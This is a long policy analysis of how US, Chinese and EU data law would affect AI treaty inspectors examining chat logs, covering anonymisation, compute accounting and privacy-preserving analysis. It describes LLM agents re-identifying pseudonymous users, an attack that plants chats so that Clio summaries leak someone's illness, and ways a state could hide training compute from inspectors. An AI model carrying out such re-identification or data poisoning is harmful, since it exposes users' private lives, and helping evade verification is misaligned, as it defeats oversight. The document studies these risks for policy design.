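The Protecting Americans' Data from Foreign Adversaries Act of 2024 applies to fewer countries than Part 202 but to more kinds of data. It names China, Iran, North Korea and Russia, sets no minimum volume and covers private communications, which could well include chats. The act makes it unlawful for a data broker to sell this data to those countries or to "provide access to" it, as quoted in Biometric Update's *US DOJ issues final rule on foreign access to Americans PII*. A broker would therefore break the law by letting an official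 from one of those countries read the data on a screen.

The act binds only data brokers, which it defines as companies that receive something valuable for making available data they did not collect directly from the people concerned. A developer collects chats directly from the users of its own chatbot, so sharing those chats does not make it a data broker. Prompts that arrive through another firm's product may not count as collected directly, but the inspectors still give nothing in return for them. The act also exempts companies whose product is something other than access to sensitive data.

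So far, the Federal Trade Commission has pursued more obvious targets. Orrick's *FTC warns data brokers of possible violations* (2026) reports that 13 data brokers received letters that February reminding them of the act (letter template, FTC, 2026). Just Security's *Before Enforcing the New Foreign Data Law (PADFAA)* argues that Congress should fix the act before anyone enforces it, partly because its definition of a broker does not match established law and a company can violate the act unknowingly. The act has no licensing scheme, so a developer could not settle the matter by applying for a licence.

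### Approval under Chinese law

China's main restriction applies to any handover of data to a foreign judicial or law enforcement body, paid or unpaid, whereas Part 202 regulates certain deals. Article 36 of the Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, forbids organisations and individuals in China to give these bodies data stored in the country without approval from the competent Chinese authorities. Article 41 of the Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, repeats the ban for personal information.

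The Data Security Law defines data as any record of information, electronic or otherwise, so Article 36 covers power readings and chip counts as well as chats. Europe and the United States would let a company hand over most Class 1 records without special permission, but in China inspectors who count as law enforcement would need approval to receive even the electricity figures. Both articles apply to data stored in China regardless of whose it is, including a French user's chats.

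A company that seriously breaches Article 36 can be fined 5 million yuan, about $700,000, and lose its business licence. The Personal Information Protection Law allows fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5 per cent of the previous year's turnover.

Neither law sets a deadline for a decision or names the authority that would decide on an AI inspection. The Ministry of Justice handles requests for evidence in foreign civil cases, and several bodies share the work in criminal ones. For AI inspections, the government would have to choose an authority. Both laws require the authorities to handle foreign requests under China's treaties or on the basis of equality and reciprocity, so China's answer may depend on how Chinese inspectors are treated at American data centres. China has approved comparable access, when it let American regulators inspect audit firms.

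### Export routes, important data and state secrets

Approval under Article 41 does not by itself satisfy the rules on exporting personal information. Article 38 gives companies three main routes: a security assessment by China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration; certification by an approved body; or a standard contract with the recipient. The route depends mostly on how many people's information the company exports. Under rules issued in March 2024, a company needs an assessment once it has exported the ordinary personal information of more than a million people since January 1 of the current year, or the sensitive information of 10,000. Operators of critical infrastructure need an assessment regardless of volume.

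Sensitive information includes health, religious belief, bank accounts and anything about children under 14. A single sample of 10,000 conversations would probably stay below the limit, since not every chat contains such details, but monthly samples could together exceed it within a year. Below the limit, the developer would need certification or the standard contract. An Inspectorate would dislike the contract because the recipient has to accept the Chinese regulator's supervision.

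An assessment can take 45 working days or more, far too long for a surprise visit. However, a favourable result lasts three years, so one assessment could cover a programme of monthly samples. In this respect Chinese law suits routine inspection better than the GDPR's public interest exception, which mainly allows occasional transfers.

Article 39 requires a company to tell people who will receive their information abroad and to obtain their separate consent. The official standard contract requires separate consent only if consent is the company's legal basis for the export. Therefore, if Chinese law obliged a developer to disclose the chats, the developer could avoid asking every user for consent. Article 40 requires operators of critical infrastructure and companies with very large amounts of personal information to store that information in China and pass an assessment before exporting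 it.

New rules have adjusted these routes. The State Council's regulations on network data, in force since January 2025, let companies export personal information when necessary to fulfil a legal duty. Detailed rules on certification took effect in January 2026, as did amendments to the Cybersecurity Law that raised penalties. None of these measures removed the need for approval under Articles 36 and 41. A 2025 regulation on intellectual property disputes restates that companies must follow the data laws when they send evidence to foreign investigators.

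Article 38 also allows companies to send personal information abroad under the conditions set by a treaty that China has joined. An AI treaty could therefore replace the assessment or the standard contract with its own safeguards. It is less clear that this provision would replace approval under Article 41, which has a separate reference to treaties that is addressed to the authorities, not to companies. A Chinese developer that relied on Article 38 alone would be taking a considerable risk.

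Under Chinese law, records without personal information may still count as "important data", meaning data that could directly endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public health if leaked or misused. Exporting important data requires a security assessment. Companies don't have to treat data as important unless the authorities have told them to or published a notice covering it, but the government could publish such a notice at any time. A list of every advanced chip in a province, or of the jobs running on them, would be an obvious candidate for one.

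Chinese state secrets are riskier to handle. Officials can classify a wide range of government, military and scientific information, and unlawfully supplying these secrets to a foreign body is a crime. A cloud provider may not know that a ministry's workload contains them. The US Department of Justice cites China's controls, including those on "vaguely defined" important data, to argue that its own rule is far less onerous. The department has an interest in defending its rule, but the Chinese rules do cover many more kinds of data.

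### Whether an Inspectorate is a law enforcement body

Neither Chinese law defines "foreign law enforcement body". The Chinese word for law enforcement, *zhifa*, commonly covers the work of tax offices and market regulators as well as the police. A US Commerce Department official checking companies' compliance with a treaty would very probably count as law enforcement, but a scientist on loan from a US national laboratory might not, even though she would report to the same government.

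An international organisation has a better argument that it does not need approval. Articles 36 and 41 refer to "foreign" bodies, which normally means those of other states, and Article 12 of the Personal Information Protection Law mentions international organisations separately from countries. Article 48 of the GDPR also omits international organisations, which suggests that it does not cover them. But a Chinese regulator might consider who would eventually read the records, especially if the organisation reported to the US government. Even if the argument succeeded, the rules on exports, important data and state secrets would still apply.

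It is also uncertain how these rules apply if the data never leaves the data centre. Articles 36 and 41 prohibit "providing" data to the foreign body, which could easily include showing it on a screen in China. The export rules cover data provided outside the country, including through remote access from abroad, but they apply less clearly when the official is in the data centre.

### Chinese officials in Texas

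Suppose the team visits the American cloud company's site in Texas, and its Chinese members ask for the same four classes of record as in Ireland. While they are in the United States, the rule treats them as US persons unless the attorney general has designated them individually. The Department of Justice warns that it could count as evasion if the company invited officials to Texas to buy data that it may not sell them in Beijing.

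With no payment involved, the inspection is probably not a covered transaction, and under a specific treaty it would be exempt anyway. If neither argument worked, the result would depend on the records:

- **Class 1:** power readings and chip counts are outside the rule.
- **Class 2:** a list of 400 business customers is far below the threshold of 100,000 people.
- **Class 3:** a hospital's files on 50,000 American patients would be well above the health threshold, with or without names.
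- **Class 4:** a first sample of 10,000 chats would probably be below every threshold. If one chat in ten described a different American's health, monthly samples would pass the health threshold in the eleventh month.

The developer's code raises a separate problem under US export controls, which treat showing certain controlled technology to a foreign national as an export to that person's country, even if it happens in the United States. The Commerce Department can license this too.

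Part 202 is therefore a smaller obstacle to a treaty inspection than its subject suggests. It would matter more if companies tried to build trust without a treaty. An American developer that paid a Beijing laboratory to audit its logs, as a gesture to Chinese regulators, would need to meet all the conditions for a vendor agreement once the data reached the thresholds. The rule would bind the American company and its foreign branches, but not a subsidiary organised only under Irish law. However, executives in the United States could not direct that subsidiary to make a deal that the rule forbids them to make themselves.

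### American officials in Guizhou

Suppose that the team's American members visit a similar site in Guizhou, a province in south-western China, where a Chinese cloud company serves 400 businesses and a Chinese AI developer. Part 202 does not prevent the Americans from receiving data, but under Chinese law they would probably need approval for everything they asked for, including the power readings.

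The customer list would need closer review, because it could show which ministries and weapons manufacturers rent the most chips. To disclose the training data and the 10,000 chats, the developer would need approval under both Articles 36 and 41 and a legal basis for the disclosure. If the records left China, it would also need an export route. The 2024 rules might exempt any chats in the sample that the developer had collected from foreign users abroad and only processed in China from the export routes, but those chats would still need approval while they were stored in Guizhou.

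An American order would not help the developer. In *Cadence Design Systems v. Syntronic* (2022), a federal magistrate judge in California ordered an engineering company to bring computers from China to the United States for inspection. He held that the exception for legal obligations in China's privacy law covered an American court's order. Chinese authorities, who could fine the developer, are unlikely to accept that a foreign judge can create such an obligation.

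### What each government could waive

China's executive could open the site in Guizhou largely on its own authority, but the US president could remove only some of the obstacles in Texas.

| Rule | What the executive could do | What would need legislation |
|---|---|---|
| US: Part 202 | Grant a licence, conclude an agreement that qualifies for the exemption, or repeal the rule | Nothing |
| US: 2024 act on data brokers | Decline to bring cases | An exemption, if the act applied at all |
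| US: Stored Communications Act | Very little for chats without valid consent | An exception for inspectors |
| China: Articles 36 and 41 | Approve the request | Ending the need for approval |
| China: export of personal information | Approve an assessment, change the thresholds or add a legal basis by regulation | Changing the conditions in the statute itself |
| China: important data and state secrets | Reclassify the records or approve their disclosure | Changing the statutory system of control |

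The president can repeal Part 202 because it rests on emergency powers and an executive order. Only Congress can change the 2024 act and the Stored Communications Act, so a Chinese negotiator would have good reason to ask whether Congress had agreed to the parts of the deal that require changing them.

American negotiators would worry more about how long Chinese permission would last. Officials who can approve an inspection in a week can withdraw approval just as fast, or reclassify the chip counts as important data. Washington could revoke a licence under Part 202 equally quickly. A treaty could reduce this risk by requiring each government, before the first visit, to issue permissions that last for a fixed period. If one government withdrew its permissions, the other would no longer have to admit inspectors.

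## Anonymising AI conversations

The GDPR's limits on disclosure and export apply only to personal data. If the developer in the Irish case could anonymise its sample of 10,000 conversations, it could send them to inspectors in any country without an Irish law, an adequacy decision or treaty safeguards. That would remove most of the European obstacles, but the chats would still count under the American rule on bulk data.

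Removing account names is not enough to anonymise a log. If the developer replaces each name with a random code, the log is only pseudonymised, because the developer can use its own records to match each code to its user. Users also describe themselves in what they type, and replacing their names with codes leaves that text unchanged.

### The legal test

Under the GDPR's preamble, data are anonymous if nobody can identify the person they relate to by means reasonably likely to be used, taking account of cost, time and available technology. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) explain how to apply this test. The EDPB adopted them in July as a draft for public consultation, and they may still change.

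For the EDPB, identifying someone means distinguishing them from others in a given setting, even without knowing their name, so that somebody could treat them differently. On a street where many people wear black suits and many are walking dogs, the combination of the two details identifies someone if only one person in a black suit is walking a dog, although neither detail would be enough alone.

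The risk of identification must be insignificant in practice, but it need not be zero. A company can disregard a method of identification that is impossible, would take disproportionate time, money or labour, or, within limits, is illegal. The recipient's lack of skill is not enough reason to disregard a method if the recipient could easily hire someone who has the skill.

### EDPS v SRB

The leading case on coded data arose from the collapse of a Spanish bank, Banco Popular, in 2017. Afterwards, the Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, invited former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation. It received 23,822 comments from 2,855 people (Chiara, 2025, *The Court of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach to EU Data Protection*). The SRB gave each comment a random 33-digit code and sent 1,104 of them to the consultancy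 Deloitte, which had valued the bank. Deloitte never saw the commenters' names, and only the SRB could match the codes to them.

Several authors complained to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, because the SRB had not told them that Deloitte would receive their comments. The SRB replied that Deloitte had received no personal data. A lower court sided with the SRB, but the CJEU overturned that judgment in September 2025. The Court applied the data protection regulation for EU institutions, which defines personal data in essentially the same way as the GDPR.

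According to the CJEU's press release *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), the Court reasoned that personal opinions are necessarily linked to the people who hold them, so the EDPS did not need to examine the comments further to conclude that they related to their authors. The same is probably true of most prompts in which users say what they think. But the Court rejected the EDPS's view that pseudonymised data are always personal data for everyone. If a recipient has no realistic way to identify the authors, the data may not be personal for that recipient.

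Chiara derives four conditions from the judgment. The sender's safeguards must prevent anyone from attributing the data to a person, and the recipient must be unable to remove those safeguards. The recipient must also be unable to identify people by other means, and must not make the data available to somebody who can. Replacing account names with codes could satisfy the first two conditions for the inspectors. Whether the third is met depends on what users wrote, and whether the fourth is met depends on where the inspectors send the chats.

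The SRB still lost on the point the commenters had complained about. Its duty to tell them who would receive their comments arose when it collected the comments, and at that time it knew who had written them. A developer must therefore tell users that the Inspectorate may receive their conversations, even if the inspectors could never identify anyone.

Pseudonymising the logs would also help the inspectors more than the developer. The EDPB considers that a company which can still identify people must treat the data as personal and meet all its GDPR obligations, even if the data are anonymous for the recipient. The developer would therefore still need a legal basis under Article 6 to disclose the chats. Whether the transfer rules would apply is less clear. The developer could argue that the inspectors would hold nothing that needed protection, but a cautious regulator might answer that the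 developer was still exporting personal data.

The result would be different for an audit firm that checked logs on the developer's behalf. According to the EDPB, whether data is personal for a firm that processes it for someone else depends on whether the client can identify the people concerned. The chats would remain personal data for the audit firm, even if it saw only codes in place of names.

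### The EDPB's three criteria

The EDPB's draft sets out three criteria for testing whether a dataset is anonymous:

- **No Record Isolation:** the data contain no unique combination of details about a single person.
- **No Linkage:** nobody can match a record with information about the same person from another source.
- **No Inference:** nobody can use the data to draw a conclusion about one identifiable person that could affect that person's rights or interests. Conclusions that anyone could reach from general knowledge do not count.

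A company can safely treat a dataset as anonymous if it meets all three criteria. If the dataset fails one, the company must investigate further, because the failure may not be enough to identify anybody. It can test whether anyone at all could identify a person from the data, which is simpler and more cautious, or whether each likely recipient could.

Chat logs are difficult to anonymise. The EDPB warns that re-identification works best on individual records containing many precise details, such as a long conversation about someone's job, family and health. All the data known to relate to the same person count as one record, so 40 chats that carry the same code form a single, very detailed record. The developer could reduce the risk by giving each chat its own code, or no code at all.

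Some chats would easily count as anonymous, such as a request to convert 12 miles into kilometres, which could have come from anyone. But the EDPB would call a dataset anonymous only if the risk of identification were insignificant for every person in it. If a dataset mixes personal and anonymous data and nobody handles the two separately, the GDPR applies to the whole set. A single identifiable user among the 10,000 conversations would therefore make the sample personal data.

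### One prompt without its names

Suppose that the sample includes this invented prompt:

> My name is Niamh Corrigan and I'm the vet on Inishvarna. I've had panic attacks since the ferry accident in March, and I have to give evidence at the inquiry on the 14th. Please help me write to Dr Walsh about changing my medication. My brother mustn't find out, because he was the skipper.

A program that masks names would remove "Niamh Corrigan", "Inishvarna" and "Dr Walsh". The reader would still know that the author is an island vet, that she is a witness at an inquiry into a ferry accident in March, and that her brother was the skipper. The chat's timestamp gives the year. Few ferry accidents lead to a public inquiry, and a newspaper report would probably name the skipper. The reader could then look for a vet with the same surname, or check the inquiry's list of witnesses.

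The masked prompt fails all three criteria. Its combination of details is almost certainly unique, the reader can link it to a newspaper report, and the reader can then infer that a particular woman takes medication for panic attacks. The prompt also identifies her brother.

The developer could delete more, until all that remained was a message thousands of people could have written: "I've had panic attacks. Please help me write to my doctor about changing my medication." But a person or program would have to make the same kind of judgement about every other conversation in the sample, deciding, for example, that mentioning a ferry accident identifies someone while mentioning a cold in March does not.

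Deleting that much text would also interfere with the inspection. If inspectors re-ran a shortened prompt, they would get a different answer from the logged one, so an honest developer could appear to be cheating. The shortened record would no longer match the cryptographic string.

A computer could check the original records before the developer redacts them, but then the inspectors might have little reason to take copies. Redaction would also remove evidence useful to inspectors looking for misuse, since an employer's name that shows that a user is a genuine security tester may identify the user too.

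### Re-identification by language models

A determined reader might identify the vet in half an hour, but nobody would spend that long on each of 10,000 chats. AI agents have removed much of the protection that this effort provided. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested agents on 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, whose profiles linked to their LinkedIn pages. The researchers summarised each user's posts, removed names and other direct identifiers, and gave the result to an agent that could search the web. It correctly identified 226 users and named the wrong person 25 times. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. These users had not tried to hide who they were, and Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that most pseudonymous accounts would be much harder to identify.

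Lermen and colleagues also tested their agent on interviews that are closer to chatbot conversations. Anthropic had published partly redacted transcripts in which its AI asked people how they used AI at work. The agent tried to identify 33 scientists who had discussed their past research. It appeared to identify nine correctly and two wrongly, but the researchers had to judge the matches by hand because nobody had published the true identities.

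Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, searched all 1,250 interviews in the collection and found 43 matches (about 3.4 per cent) that survived several rounds of checking. Even if the rate for chats were a hundred times lower, a sample of 10,000 would still contain about three identifiable people. The comparison is rough because interviewees talk about their work at length, while many prompts are short.

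To measure success, Wen and Li generated 822 synthetic interviews based on real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit. The most successful models identified the person in about 48 per cent of them. Wen and Li then took 143 transcripts that at least one model had identified and masked the names with Presidio, a widely used Microsoft program. At least one model still identified the person in 85.3 per cent of these. This figure can't be applied to the general public, because the test used people with a public presence online and transcripts that a model had already identified. It does show that masking names achieves little when a text is already identifiable. Presidio changed only 0.42 per cent of the characters and left descriptions of jobs, projects and dates in place.

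Replacing identifying details with plausible false ones worked better, reducing the models' average success from 75 to 34 per cent. Some models discounted the resulting contradictions as transcription errors. The method would be a poor choice for an inspection anyway, because the developer would be deliberately falsifying the records it gave the Inspectorate.

Wen and Li also had the models rate their confidence. High-confidence answers from the six strongest configurations were correct 89 to 97 per cent of the time. In one of the EDPB's examples, an analyst correctly infers one employee's salary, but the technique does not count as effective under the legal test because the analyst cannot tell which of the many inferences is correct. That defence is not available when a model's confidence ratings identify its correct answers.

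Cutting off access to the web would help, but three models still identified the interviewee in 15 to 28 per cent of the interviews from what they had learned in training. Telling the models to respect privacy reduced average success to 22 per cent, but many of them still found the person's name during the search and left it out of the answer. An inspector who wanted the name could use an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the provider's safeguards.

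In *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026) tested whether a computer could match an anonymous chat to a user whose earlier chats it already had, rather than looking for people's names. They used more than 175,000 real conversations from two collections whose publishers had already filtered out personal details. Because the method needs a user's chat history, it would suit a chatbot company better than a foreign official who had never seen the user's prompts.

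The results depended heavily on the kind of conversation. Among programmers using coding agents, the method correctly matched at least one chat for 50 to 75 per cent of only about 30 known users. Among general chatbot users, it did so for up to 10 per cent of 500 to 1,500 known users. In both cases, the researchers set the method to falsely match no more than 10 per cent of unknown users. Rewriting the prompts in a uniform style, or replacing names and unusual phrases with placeholders, made little difference.

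Pham and colleagues also grouped chats by author without knowing who anyone was. The groups were far from perfect but much better than chance. An Inspectorate that received a new sample every month could use the same technique to connect one person's chats over time, even if the developer had removed every code. A user who revealed little in any one conversation might be identifiable from six of them together.

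### What inspectors could do with coded chats

The same file could be anonymous for one recipient and personal data for another, so the developer has to consider who might receive it. The Inspectorate might be unable to identify anyone but be reasonably likely to pass the chats to a member state. Under paragraph 21 of the draft guidelines, the chats would then be personal data for the state and, indirectly, for the Inspectorate if the EDPB's test could not rule out that the state had the means to identify users.

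Paragraph 30 lists the kinds of people and organisations that may be able to identify someone, including foreign intelligence agencies. These agencies may have extensive data and computing power and may not be bound by the laws that restrict domestic agencies. The developer would not have to consider every foreign agency, but it would struggle to justify ignoring one whose government had sent an official to collect the file. The EDPB also cautions against assuming that a recipient has no motive, because motives are hard to prove and can change.

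The treaty could prohibit re-identification. Paragraphs 32 and 33 let a company assume that people will obey such a law unless there is enough evidence of a concrete risk that they won't. The evidence might be that nobody monitors or enforces the ban, that breaking it would be worth the risk, or that people have ignored similar bans before. As with limits on onward sharing, a company could therefore rely more on a ban if it applied to the staff of an independent international organisation than if it applied to officials who return to their ministries.

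A confidentiality agreement would be even weaker. Under paragraph 34, a company should not treat a contractual promise as a legal prohibition and should use it only to complement technical protections. The parties can revise or ignore a contract. Having an inspector sign the developer's standard non-disclosure agreement would therefore not make the chats anonymous.

Inspectors' own powers could also make coded chats personal data. In *Breyer*, a 2016 case about internet addresses, the CJEU held that a website operator could identify visitors if it had a legal way to obtain the necessary information from their internet providers. The EDPB concludes more generally that a legal right of access to additional information is a means reasonably likely to be used. If the treaty let inspectors demand the account behind any suspicious chat, coded chats would probably be personal data for them from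 the start. The drafters could give that power to a separate Irish authority, but this would help only if inspectors could not obtain the names through it.

Any assessment would also need regular review. The EDPB expects AI agents to make re-identification easier, and if the risk stops being insignificant, anonymous data become personal again. If an Inspectorate kept its samples for ten years, whether they stayed anonymous would depend on what models could do by then.

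### The proposal to redefine personal data

The European Commission's version of the Digital Omnibus could have made coded chats easier to share. Under its text, if an organisation could not identify the person behind some information, that information would not be personal for it merely because somebody else could, including a later recipient. This is close to the opposite of paragraph 21. An Inspectorate that could not identify users might have held their chats outside the GDPR, even if it expected to pass them to a member state that could identify them.

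The data protection authorities objected in a joint opinion. White reports that the European Data Protection Supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, warned that the change would "significantly narrow the concept of personal data". The member states had opposed the amendment since February, and the Council of the EU left it out of its October position.

The Council would still add rules on pseudonymisation. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026), an article on the German news site netzpolitik.org, reports that the EDPB would give technical and legal advice to help companies apply pseudonymisation and anonymisation consistently. One aim is to make AI training easier. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position.

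Rudl expects the European Parliament to settle its own position in February 2027. Members have proposed more than 1,000 amendments on the GDPR and electronic privacy, which the privacy campaign group noyb analysed for its *Ranking*. The Commission's definition could therefore return in some form, but for now a developer preparing for an inspection has to work with the existing definition.

### The ChatGPT logs

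A US copyright case has tested whether a court will let outsiders examine millions of chats with users' names removed. The New York Times and other news publishers are suing OpenAI and Microsoft, partly because they say ChatGPT can reproduce their articles. In May 2024 they asked for chat logs related to their content. OpenAI answered that it could not readily search them. It compresses old conversations for storage, so to find every chat that mentions a newspaper, it would have to decompress billions of them.

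On May 13, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs it would otherwise delete. This applied even if a user had requested deletion or a privacy law required it, so the order initially made no exception for Europeans with a right to erasure under the GDPR. OpenAI complied while it challenged the order. Its duty to keep new chats ended that September. It still had to retain some of the chats it had already saved, but OpenAI said these did not include chats from users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK.

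The parties also argued about the size of the sample. According to a court filing by OpenAI (2025), the publishers first proposed more than 1.4 billion conversations and then asked the court for 120 million. They eventually accepted 20 million, the number OpenAI had offered. In August 2025 the publishers selected the conversations from a list of metadata, and OpenAI began to decompress and de-identify them.

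In October the publishers asked for the entire sample. OpenAI wanted to search it for relevant conversations and hand over only those. The publishers had estimated that between 0.001 and 0.006 per cent of ChatGPT conversations were likely to be relevant, which would be 200 to 1,200 of the 20 million. On November 10, Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million in de-identified form. She cited a case in which Anthropic had to produce a sample of five million records, and held that OpenAI had not explained why the existing protections were inadequate. These included a protective order, which restricts who can see confidential material in a lawsuit and how they can use it.

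OpenAI objected that the judge had not weighed the value of the chats against the harm to privacy. It called the order one of the largest transfers of private information ever required by a federal trial court. It also argued that the Anthropic case was different, because Anthropic had volunteered its whole sample. Users ask ChatGPT for help with intimate letters, immigration problems and money, and none of them were in court to object. OpenAI added that other plaintiffs had since asked to inspect the same 20 million chats.

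Judge Wang refused to reconsider in December, and on January 5, 2026, District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her order. He held that the court did not have to choose the least intrusive way of producing evidence, and that even chats that reproduced no articles could be relevant to OpenAI's fair use defence. OpenAI had relied on a case about secretly recorded telephone calls, but he found that ChatGPT users differed because they had chosen to send their words to the company. In his view, the reduced sample, the removal of identifying details and the protective order gave users enough protection. The lawsuits were still pending in November, according to the Authors Alliance's *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2026).

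OpenAI wanted to hand over only the chats that its searches found, but the court accepted that the other side could need a complete sample, even if almost every chat in it was innocent. An Inspectorate checking for undeclared models could make the same argument if a developer offered only the conversations it considered relevant, because the Inspectorate would need to know that the developer had not removed the evidence.

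The rulings are much less helpful on anonymity. Neither judge had to decide whether the chats were anonymous in the European sense, and if nobody could have identified the users, the protective order would have been largely unnecessary for their privacy. Under the EDPB's draft, a company should not even describe data as "de-identified" if people are still identifiable. The rulings are also of little help on the Stored Communications Act, which OpenAI did not cite in its objections of November 24.

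The protective order would also work less well against foreign inspectors. A foreign official who breached it by searching for a user's name after returning home might be promoted, while a lawyer in New York who did the same could face sanctions and lose her career.

The publishers made their first request in May 2024 and won the ruling 20 months later. A similar delay would also be too long for inspectors, because the developer would probably have replaced the model they wanted to check by the time they received a sample.

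## Answering inspectors' questions without releasing the logs

A developer that cannot anonymise its conversations can leave them where they are and answer the inspectors' questions instead. The inspectors in the Irish case need 10,000 chats only to learn how much computing the site did, what people used the models for, and whether the declared models wrote the logged replies. Software can answer these questions, at least roughly, without showing anyone a prompt, and most of the verification proposals assume that it will. But European law still applies to software that reads the logs, and some answers will make inspectors want to see the records.

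### Compute accounting

Compute accounting checks whether a site's declared work explains all the computing that its chips did. It needs only Class 1 records and the companies' declarations. Inspectors first estimate the total number of operations:

> operations = chips × peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the fraction of the chips' peak speed that the work achieves. It is below 100 per cent because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. Suppose the Irish site has 10,000 AI chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second, and they run at 40 per cent utilisation for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds. The total is 10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,776,000, or about 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations.

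The inspectors then subtract the declared work. If the developer reports 2 × 10²⁵ operations for a training run and the cloud company reports 0.9 × 10²⁵ for everything else, 0.2 × 10²⁵ remain unexplained. Under a treaty that required companies to declare every training run above 10²⁵ operations, the remainder would be too small to include an undeclared one.

Utilisation is the least certain figure in the calculation. At 50 per cent, the site would have performed 3.9 × 10²⁵ operations and the remainder would be about 10²⁵, roughly the size of a run the company would have to declare. In 2025, Baker and colleagues still listed estimating the best achievable utilisation, and the corresponding power draw, as an open research problem.

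Small amounts of unexplained computation can also add up across sites. Scher and Thiergart warn that a state could spread one large training run over several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each. It could hide as much computation at five sites with 0.2 × 10²⁵ unexplained operations each as at one site with 10²⁵. Inspectors would therefore need figures from every large site, and would have to trust that nobody had hidden chips elsewhere.

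Scher and Thiergart consider one physical restriction especially promising. Engineers would keep the fast connections within a group of, say, 128 chips but sharply limit how much data could enter or leave the group. Users' prompts and replies would fit within that limit, but the much larger flows of data needed to train a big model across many groups would not. Inspectors would have to visit the site and monitor the equipment, but they would not need to see any code.

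Compute accounting raises the fewest legal problems, at least outside China, where companies would probably need approval to share even these figures. But the method measures only how much computing the chips did, and someone could misuse a finished model with very little computing.

### Totals from conversations

A program has to read what people wrote to a model to find out what they use it for. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that Anthropic built to study conversations with its chatbot, Claude. A model reads each conversation and answers a question about it, such as what task the user wanted done, while leaving out private details. The software groups similar answers into clusters and drops any cluster with too few conversations or accounts. A model then describes each remaining cluster, and another check removes descriptions that contain private information.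 Analysts see only the descriptions and the totals.

In a test on 19,476 synthetic chats with known topics, Clio reconstructed the categories with 94 per cent accuracy, compared with 5 per cent for random guessing. In an audit of 5,000 real conversations, no private information reached the final clusters. Clio cost $48.81 per 100,000 conversations, so analysing the three million needed to look for one-in-a-million misuse would cost about $1,500. However, Clio would probably drop the handful of conversations the inspectors were looking for, because they would form too small a cluster.

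Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot with outside groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Each group wrote questions about roughly 250,000 conversations, and Claude answered them on Anthropic's servers. The groups received only descriptions and totals.

The pilot relied on more trust than rival states would have. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) explains that staff reviewed every open-ended cluster and removed or redacted between 1.8 and 3.3 per cent of them in each study. They withheld descriptions of how users had got around Claude's safeguards, which inspectors might particularly want to see. The pilot also excluded business and API customers. An Inspectorate would need to choose the sample itself and check which program the company ran on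 it.

Inspectors would also need to word their questions carefully. If a question requires Claude to name a problem in every conversation, Claude will find one, however minor. Two runs on the same data produce different clusters. In earlier tests, about 3 per cent of conversations did not clearly fit their cluster's description. Anthropic advises against using the descriptions to measure how common a harm is and recommends fixed categories instead. Inspectors would therefore do better to ask whether a conversation requests instructions for making a pathogen, with "no" and "unclear" among the possible answers, than to ask what is dangerous about it.

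### Attacks on the totals

For the pilot, Anthropic gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks and $1,000 of Claude credits to try to identify users from the published clusters. They identified nobody, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum number of users per cluster substantially.

A more aggressive attacker might do better. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) planted specially written chats in a local copy of Clio to make its summaries reveal someone else's illness. They used synthetic medical chats mixed with 1,000 real conversations, and assumed the attacker knew the target's age, gender and one symptom. When the copy ran on Claude models, the attack found the right disease in 39 per cent of cases, against 22 per cent for guessing without the summaries. In a separate test, Clio's final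 privacy check missed major leaks.

The attack worked less often on bigger datasets. With 100,000 conversations and five known symptoms, it extracted the disease from only 2 per cent of the target chats, but every answer it gave was correct.

Anthropic considers an attack that plants chats possible but far too difficult to be worth the reward. It publishes the sampling period only after a study, so an attacker would not know when to plant the chats or what the researchers were asking. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, could learn the study's design in advance.

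Their objection is stronger for a treaty inspection. An official from a rival state might help write the questions, and that state's intelligence service could open thousands of accounts. One precaution is to sample only from a period that ended before anyone proposed the questions. This would not work for monthly inspections that repeat the same questions.

### Differential privacy

Accurate totals can reveal something about one person. In an example from the EDPB, a company pays its six engineers €550,000 in total, and five of them belong to a team that costs €480,000. Anyone who sees both totals can work out that the sixth engineer earns €70,000. Inspectors could do the same by asking how many chats mentioned a toxin, then asking again with one university's accounts left out.

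Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn this way by adding random noise to each answer. A method has this property if, for any two datasets that differ by one record and any set of possible results:

> P(result with the record) ≤ e^ε × P(result without the record)

Here P is the probability of getting a result in that set, and ε (epsilon) is a number chosen in advance. The closer ε is to zero, the less the result can reveal about any one record.

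Suppose 137 of the 10,000 conversations mention a controlled toxin. Adding or removing one conversation changes the count by at most one, so the computer can add noise from a Laplace distribution with a scale of 1/ε. This distribution is a bell-like curve with a sharp peak at zero. If ε is 0.5, the scale is 2. If the computer draws −3.2, the inspectors see 133.8. About 95 per cent of draws are within 6 of zero, so the noise is usually small compared with a count of 137.

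The noise matters a great deal if the true count is 0 or 1. The inspectors would see a result of 1 or more about 30 per cent of the time if no conversation mentioned the toxin, and 50 per cent of the time if one did. The ratio between these probabilities is 1.65, or e^0.5, which is the most that the definition allows. An inspector who needs to know whether a single violation took place cannot find out from this number, because the method is designed to hide that information.

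Each extra question weakens the privacy guarantee. Ten questions about the same sample at ε = 0.5 each give a combined ε of up to 5, which means that including or removing one conversation could change the probability of a given set of answers by a factor of up to e⁵, or about 148. A treaty would have to set a total ε for each sample and decide how to divide it between questions. It should also require the guarantee to cover all of a user's conversations together, because a guarantee that covers one conversation at a time gives much less protection to someone who appears in 40.

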